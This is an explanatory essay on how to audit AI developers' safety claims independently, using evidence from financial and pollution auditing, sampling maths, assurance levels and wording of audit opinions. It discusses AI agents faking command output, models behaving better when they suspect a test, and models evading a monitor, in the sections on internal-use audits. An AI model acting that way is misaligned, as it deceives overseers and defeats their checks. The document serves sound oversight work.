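The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

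Working with the regulator, the economists divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they changed several things together:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check;
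- in the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. The economists took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors flagged was over the limit, only 41 of every 93 plants with a clean report were within it, so a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to at most 44%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy their clients.

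Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The same pattern appeared among auditors who worked in both groups at once, so the reforms hadn't simply attracted more honest people. The plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The plants that polluted most made the largest cuts.

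The most encouraging result for AI is that the same auditors behaved differently under different incentives. If a developer stopped choosing and paying its auditors, the same experts might give more accurate reports. Back-checks also work for AI claims that rest on repeatable measurements. A second team could regrade a random sample of the transcripts behind a refusal rate, or rerun some of the tests, but repeating an interview in which an employee hinted at a problem would be much harder.

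The economists introduced the reforms as a package, so their experiment gives only limited evidence on how much each one contributed. If auditors became honest mainly because someone might check their readings, paying them centrally from a pooled fund without back-checks could achieve less than the full package did.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign among them at random. Only a few organisations can assess whether training rewarded subversion. Choosing randomly among three of them still stops the developer from picking its favourite, but it offers less protection than choosing among dozens. Gujarat's regulator could also punish the plants. Unless someone acts on a bad report, more honest auditing may not lead to safer models.

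The biggest difference is that auditors in Gujarat could take readings at the chimney themselves, whereas an AI auditor often receives records that the developer's staff have selected. Changing who paid the auditors would have achieved far less if the plants had been allowed to collect the samples themselves.

### Independence by permission at Meta

The studies that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 US election show that some of this problem can remain even when nobody pays the outsiders. The academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, studied how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. In three experiments, the team changed what consenting users saw, for example by showing posts chronologically instead of in the usual algorithm's order. None of the changes significantly affected the measures of political polarisation.

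Meta's staff handled the raw data, partly to protect users' privacy. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote that its independence was "by permission from Meta" and that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics. Meta's staff knew far more than the academics about which data existed and how the platforms worked, so the academics depended on them even to know what they could ask for.

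In their defence, the academics pointed to the rules they had agreed with Meta. They took no pay from the company, and they registered their hypotheses and methods before analysing the results. The lead academics had final say over the papers' content. Meta could review the papers for privacy and legal problems but could not block a finding it disliked. These protections are strong, better than those in several of the AI agreements, and they address the suspicion that Meta edited the conclusions. Wagner's point about knowledge still applies, because an academic can't plan to study a question if she doesn't know that the relevant data exist.

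A later dispute shows why that gap matters. In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. These changes reduced how much news users saw from untrustworthy sources. The comparison group therefore saw less of this news than usual, which could make the usual algorithm look better than it was. The researchers stood by their study, and Facebook had discussed some of the emergency changes publicly, so it hadn't simply concealed them. But readers could easily assume the results applied to Facebook's normal algorithm.

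An AI auditor faces the same danger if a developer tightens a safety filter during her test. She should ask for a dated list of every change made to the model and its safeguards during the test, and check it against a second source. To check explanations of the data, she can ask two employees on different teams the same question separately and investigate any differences in their answers. She could also hire a former employee to explain the systems, although that brings back the problem of staff movement.

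### Changing who chooses and pays

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reforms. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, pay them with fees from developers that opt in, and assign them to companies, so developers would still fund the audits but no longer choose their auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest a private version, in which a fund selects and pays assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. That looks affordable, given that Anthropic expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but they also want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are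 AI developers, to convene the founders and provide the initial funding. The fund would therefore need rules that stop a company from cutting its contribution after a bad report.

Both plans would make the next contract depend less on a favourable verdict, but neither alone would give the assigned auditor a better view of the records. The clearinghouse's fees are also optional, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out. The plan would be stronger if staying out had consequences, for instance if governments bought only from audited companies, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for high-stakes uses.

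Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB in financial auditing. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would be well suited to running back-checks. If it only inspected auditors' qualifications and paperwork, it could easily miss the kind of false reporting found in Gujarat.

Its standards would also have to cover the right things, because even an honest auditor can give a developer a useful certificate by answering a trivial question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

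**Rotation** addresses dependence that builds up over time. Koivula and Tlaie would replace an assessor after a set period at one company, in line with British rules for listed companies. EY's decade as Wirecard's auditor suggests why a new assessor might help. But METR analysed Anthropic's data over about 11 weeks, and a new team would have to relearn much of the material from Anthropic's staff. Frequent rotation could therefore make auditors more dependent on the developer's explanations. Replacing part of the team each year would bring in newcomers while keeping someone who remembers what the developer said last time. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer in either direction, which would help limit the influence of job offers.

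Several competing intermediaries could provide the second channel in the table above, but only under two conditions. First, the developer must not be free to drop the strictest one, or the intermediaries will compete to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Second, at least two intermediaries must examine the same claim using separately obtained records. OpenAI's four assessors work on largely different questions, so they may never notice each other's mistakes. The evaluators' letter asks companies to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ, which is useful only if their subjects overlap.

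### Expertise and central power

Many people who know how to examine a frontier training run learned it at an AI company, and some still hold shares they can't sell yet, as Koivula and Tlaie note. A rule that excluded all of them might leave the work to people who would miss problems. This objection has some merit, and estimating the risk of capture can show how much.

The auditor again starts with 70% confidence in the claim and can choose between two teams. The close team catches every false claim when it is honest but has a 20% chance of capture. The distant team has only a 2% chance of capture but misses 30% of false claims even when it is honest. Both pass true claims 95% of the time. A pass raises her confidence to about 92% if it comes from the close team and about 88% if it comes from the distant one. With these numbers, she would be better off with the close team's experts, despite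 their conflicts of interest. If she uses both teams and they work independently, two passes raise her confidence to about 97%.

The objection justifies including some insiders, but not relying on them alone. Bak-Coleman describes American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules that let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help an audit team find the right logs and leave the verdict to colleagues without such ties.

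A central clearinghouse or overseer may give developers and politicians a single organisation to influence. The Federation of American Scientists itself says that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan pressure. Overseers can also lose staff to the firms they oversee. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that included altering past audit work after receiving stolen information about inspections by its overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Some of that information came from people who had left the PCAOB for KPMG. Discussing embedded evaluators, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

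If a captured clearinghouse chose every auditor, the auditors would no longer be independent of one another, and hiring two of them might add little. The danger depends on how much the clearinghouse is allowed to do. A clearinghouse that stores all the records, assigns the auditors, edits their reports and checks their work could hide a bad result at any stage, whereas one that only collects fees and assigns auditors from an accredited list would have far fewer opportunities. It could assign auditors using random numbers from a public lottery, so that anyone could check that it hadn't steered a developer towards a lenient auditor. A separate body should run the back-checks, and auditors should be free to publish without the clearinghouse's approval.

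## Choosing an audit design and wording the verdict

An auditor can rarely be sure that an intermediary is independent, but she can choose a design that relies less on its honesty. She then has to word her verdict so that readers can tell how much it still relies on the intermediary being honest.

### Seven designs

| Design | Claims it can check | Whom the auditor must trust | What it cannot reveal | Time and access |
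|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report with signed statements | None directly, though it makes someone answerable for facts that no test reaches | The developer, for everything | Anything the developer missed or hid | Days; no access |
| Summary by the intermediary | Whether someone with better access agrees with the developer | The intermediary, and whoever supplied its records | The evidence behind the judgement | Days for the auditor; deep access for the intermediary |
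| Sample drawn by the auditor | Rates and scores in existing records | Whoever made the records | Runs missing from the set | Weeks; transcripts and job logs |
| Auditor's code run by the intermediary | Counts and averages over records too sensitive to show | Whoever runs the code | Failures that the code does not recognise | Weeks; no raw records, but staff time to review the code |
| Embedded assessment | Claims about training, internal use and company conduct | The staff who grant access and explain the data | Records and people outside the agreed scope | Months; deep access |
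| Secure enclave | A particular model's score on private tests | The chip manufacturer, and whoever hosts the machine | Earlier attempts, and behaviour outside the tests | Weeks, largely for contracts and code review; special hardware |
| Fresh tests on the model | Refusals, capabilities and other behaviour that a test can provoke | The developer, to supply the right version and settings | Past conduct, very rare behaviour, and anything the model hides during tests | Weeks to months; access to the model |

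The times are rough, because auditors have used few of these designs often enough to know what they normally take.

An insurer who reads METR's report on Anthropic has a summary by an intermediary, even though METR carried out an embedded assessment. Before relying on a summary, she should find out which of the other designs it is based on. A summary of a random sample is much stronger evidence than a summary of the developer's own report.

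An embedded assessment can address more kinds of claim than any other design in the table, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine her independence. For example, if she keeps her notes on a company laptop, the developer may be able to read them and learn which suspicions she plans to investigate. The paper recommends that the agreement cover access, security, independence and legal protection for the evaluator, but says it is hard to predict every form of access she will need. She should therefore negotiate a way to make further requests, and keep a list of them.

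### Four questions, in order

The auditor can choose among the designs by answering these questions:

1. What type of claim is it?
2. Whose dishonesty would matter most?
3. Which secrets are at stake?
4. What is the cheapest combination of designs that would expose a false claim?

The type of claim is the first thing to consider because it can rule out a design completely. For example, new tests can't show whether a manager overruled a warning last March. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes confirmation, which examines how the developer did its own assessment, from robustness testing, which uses different methods to check whether the safety conclusion holds. The claim "Our agent failed 0.5% of the time on this test" requires confirmation, but "Our agent is safe to leave unsupervised" also requires robustness testing, because the 0.5% could be accurate even if the test doesn't show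 how the agent behaves unsupervised.

An auditor can find the party whose dishonesty matters most by imagining each party lying while everyone else is honest, and asking whether she would notice. Often it is the developer's evaluation team, but it could be a custodian that holds the only copy of the records. It could also be the model under test, since OpenAI's agents faked some of the command output in the Hugging Face transcripts.

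Developers tend to raise confidentiality first. If the auditor lets them, it may determine the design before anyone has asked whether that design could detect a lie. If she considers confidentiality third, it helps her choose among designs that could. She may have her code run on the transcripts if they contain customers' data, or use an enclave if the prompts are private.

For the last question, she lists the ways in which the claim could be false and estimates how likely her checks are to miss each one:

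chance that a false claim passes = sum over all the ways of (chance that it is false in this way × chance that every check misses it)

A second check adds little if it misses the same problem as the first. A cheap check can be worth more than an expensive one if it covers a problem the others miss.

### A failure rate on a fixed test

Take the developer that reports 100 rule violations in 20,000 runs of its coding agent. The claim is a number from a test that someone can repeat, and the evaluation team could falsify it most easily. The auditor considers a random sample that she regrades, a comparison of the number of runs with a cloud provider's log, and 2,000 fresh runs. Her estimates, which are invented here, look like this:

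| How the claim could be false | Chance, if it is false | Sample misses it | Count misses it | Fresh runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team left out failed runs | 50% | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| The grader was too lenient | 30% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| The team tested a safer version of the agent | 20% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

With the sample alone, a false claim passes 73% of the time:

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.73

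Even an enormous sample would only reduce this to 70%. Adding the count, which may take an afternoon, reduces it to 33%:

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.33

The fresh runs alone reduce the chance that a false claim passes to 5%. If the auditor starts out 70% confident and a true claim passes 95% of the time, a pass raises her confidence to about 75% with the sample, 87% with the sample and the count, and 98% with the fresh runs. An insurer deciding on a small policy might accept 87%. For a large one, the fresh runs are probably worth the money.

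The 5% in the bottom row applies only if she tests the version customers use. If the team gives her the safer version again, the fresh runs will miss the substitution every time, and a false claim will pass 24% of the time. She can reduce that risk by running some tests through an ordinary customer account.

Repeating a test is also hard. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that these are often difficult to get. It says assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They may find errors in the original test, or find that small changes to a prompt make a large difference. The auditor should therefore reword a few of the tasks. If the agent fails far more often on the reworded tasks, the 0.5% is still correct for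 the fixed test but is weak evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere.

If the transcripts contain customers' code that the developer won't show the auditor, she can send a program to count the violations and still do the fresh runs on tasks without customer data. She can't regrade the old transcripts, but she can still check the grading on the fresh runs.

### No covert misbehaviour in internal use

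Suppose the developer claims that its models attempted no covert misbehaviour in a million internal sessions between January and June. The auditor needs the logs of those sessions. Fresh tests can't settle the claim because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and an enclave is little help because the claim isn't about a test score. Staff could leave bad sessions out of the logs, and a model could deceive honest staff, so the logs have to come from a system that the models can't alter.

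The sessions probably contain the company's unreleased code and research plans, so the developer is unlikely to let copies leave its premises, which points to an embedded assessment. Even on site, a random sample won't be enough, because finding no attempts in 1,000 sessions would still be consistent with about 3,000 attempts in the full million.

A better plan is to measure how well the company's monitor works, then run it on every session. Suppose an independent team plants 50 covert attempts and the monitor catches 45. The measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few attempts, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. The auditor then has the monitor check all million sessions and reads every alert herself. If it wrongly flags one ordinary session in 2,000, she will have about 500 false alerts to read, which is tedious but possible.

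If none of the alerts is a genuine attempt, and the monitor catches each attempt with a probability of 80%, the chance that it missed two attempts is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

She could then rule out two or more attempts with about 96% confidence, a far stronger result than she could get from the sample. However, the calculation assumes the monitor's misses are independent. A model that had found a reliable way around the monitor could make 1,000 attempts without triggering an alert. The flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggests this is a realistic concern. The people who plant the attempts should know how the monitor works and try to beat it.

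The cheapest credible design combines an embedded assessment with planted attempts, a full list of alerts, an independent count of sessions, and private interviews with the staff who handled past alerts. If staff screen the alerts before the auditor sees them, the result again depends on the staff's honesty.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments of scheming around the developer's claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This suits claims that a behaviour is absent, because everyone can agree beforehand that one genuine attempt at it would make the claim false. No audit design can ensure that the findings influence the developer's decisions, and Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if that influence is small.

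### Four levels of assurance

The auditor has to tell readers how far they can rely on her conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost figures are rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any intentional concealment |
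| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, and interviews across several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas that the auditor did not sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, decisions and relevant staff | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
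| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

A high assurance level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are terrible. Spending a long time on site isn't enough to reach a high level either. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor to base her conclusions mainly on direct evidence rather than on what the company tells her. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but the level also calls for interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams, and OpenAI chooses the interviewees.

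The levels don't fit audits through an intermediary well. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the developer's staff chose the sample, readers have little reason to accept the first assumption, however extensive the rest of the audit was. Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of whole companies, but an auditor could also give a level to each conclusion. Her report might give AAL-2 to a failure rate she reproduced and AAL-1 to a statement about training she took on trust, a difference that a single level for the whole report would hide.

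### The AEF-1 standard

The AALs describe how much confidence an audit supports. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), published by the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which the auditor worked. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, but their support isn't independent because one of their co-authors, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum.

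According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. Evaluators should be free to choose their own methods, and their pay must not depend on the results. Bak-Coleman quotes a passage requiring that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Charnock and colleagues quote another condition, that evaluators have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question. They object that AEF-1 doesn't specify which access methods are necessary in which cases, so two auditors with very different access could both report that theirs was sufficient.

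Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, which should make its report easier to compare with others. But readers need to look at the checklist's questions as well as the answers. Bak-Coleman points out that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. His old job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist, which covers only current employment. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. A completed checklist is therefore much more useful for finding restrictions than for proving independence.

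### Clean, qualified and refused opinions

Financial auditors have standard ways to say how far the evidence supports a company's accounts. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a specific problem or gap. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the missing part could affect the accounts as a whole, she issues a disclaimer, which means she refuses to give an opinion. If she has enough evidence and it shows that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout, she gives an adverse opinion.

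Someone auditing an AI developer can use the same categories. Suppose she regraded a random 600 of the coding agent's 20,000 committed runs and found 3 failures, and another 150 runs remain unexplained. The table also includes two cases where the audit went differently.

| Opinion | When it fits | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence supports the claim, and no gap could change the answer | "The agent broke the rule in fewer than 3% of its 20,150 runs." |
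| Qualified | The evidence supports the claim except for a specific gap | "The failure rate was below 1.3% in the 20,000 runs we could sample. We received no records of 150 others, and all of them may have been failures." |
| Refused | The gap is too large for the auditor to judge the claim | "We give no opinion on the failure rate, because the developer's staff chose every transcript we read." |
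| Adverse | The evidence shows that the claim is false | "The claimed rate of 0.5% is wrong. We found 30 failures in a random sample of 600." |

Both the clean and the qualified wording fit the same evidence, because they answer different claims. The auditor can't give a clean opinion on a rate of 0.5%. But even if the committed runs failed at 1.3%, the upper limit from her sample, and all 150 missing runs were failures, the overall rate would be about 2%:

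(0.013 × 20,000 + 150) / 20,150 = 410 / 20,150 ≈ 2.0%

A claim of "fewer than 3%" holds up despite both problems. So a developer that wants a clean opinion can make a more modest claim, which may still be enough for an insurer.

No auditor could honestly give a clean opinion that there were no attempts at covert misbehaviour. She could instead write, "In a million sessions from January to June, we found no covert attempts of the kinds we planted. The monitor caught 45 of the 50 attempts we planted." She should qualify her opinion if the developer withheld sessions from one research group, and refuse to give one if it withheld most of the sessions. "We found no evidence of covert misbehaviour" would be true in all of these cases, even if she had hardly looked.

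Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and draw an adverse inference. They cite two financial auditing standards, the international ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105. But an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts isn't saying that they are wrong. How much a refusal should lower her confidence depends on how readily an honest developer would also have refused. Suppose that 20% of developers with a true claim would withhold a particular log, and 60% of those with a false one. If she starts out 70% confident, a refusal lowers her confidence to about 44%:

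(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 44%

If the log would reveal a valuable chip design and every developer would withhold it, the auditor's confidence should stay at 70%. She should therefore publish the developer's reason alongside the refusal, and keep any inference from the refusal separate from her audit opinion so that readers can disagree with the inference.

The verdict also has to include the model version, the settings and the dates. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways a correct finding can mislead. An auditor may examine a company's best-behaved system while a riskier one runs elsewhere, or the company may later add a tool or loosen a filter without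 changing the model. They recommend that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when one of them changes. For the coding agent, the auditor could write that her opinion no longer applies if the developer gives the agent internet access.

Brundage and colleagues also want the final record to include the company's responses where appropriate, so that readers can see its objections and how the auditor dealt with them. They cite research from financial auditing which found that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Signing takes almost no effort, and it would be particularly useful when several organisations contribute to a report and each could blame another for a mistake.

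### A checklist for readers

Canada's innovation ministry, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it. A reader can test a report against that standard with these questions:

1. Who chose the sample? Look for a named person or a random procedure. If the developer's staff chose it, the result applies only to the records they chose.
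2. Who decided what counts as a failure? *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines joint testing between countries, treats control over the harms, tasks, metrics and scoring as a form of power. An auditor who used the developer's definition should explain why she accepted it.
3. What did the developer refuse to provide? A good report lists the auditor's requests, the answers and the reasons. If there is no list, the reader can't assume that the developer granted everything.
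4. What did anyone redact, and which conclusions depend on it? Check whether the auditor was free to answer this. Silence means little if her contract forbade her to mention redactions.
5. Which parts rest on the developer's word? Phrases such as "the company told us" and "we understand that" are clues. Cross those parts out and see whether the conclusion still follows from the rest.
6. Does the verdict still apply? Compare the version, settings and dates in the report with the product in use today.
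7. Could someone else repeat the work? *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that for Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents, the public record doesn't give the duration of access or the terms for renewing it. An evaluator whose access has ended may be unable to check her own result.
8. What result would have made the audit fail? The auditor should have written this down before she saw the data, for example "more than 15 failures in 2,000 fresh runs" or "one genuine covert attempt". If neither the report nor the reader can name such a result, the developer would have passed whether or not its claim was true.
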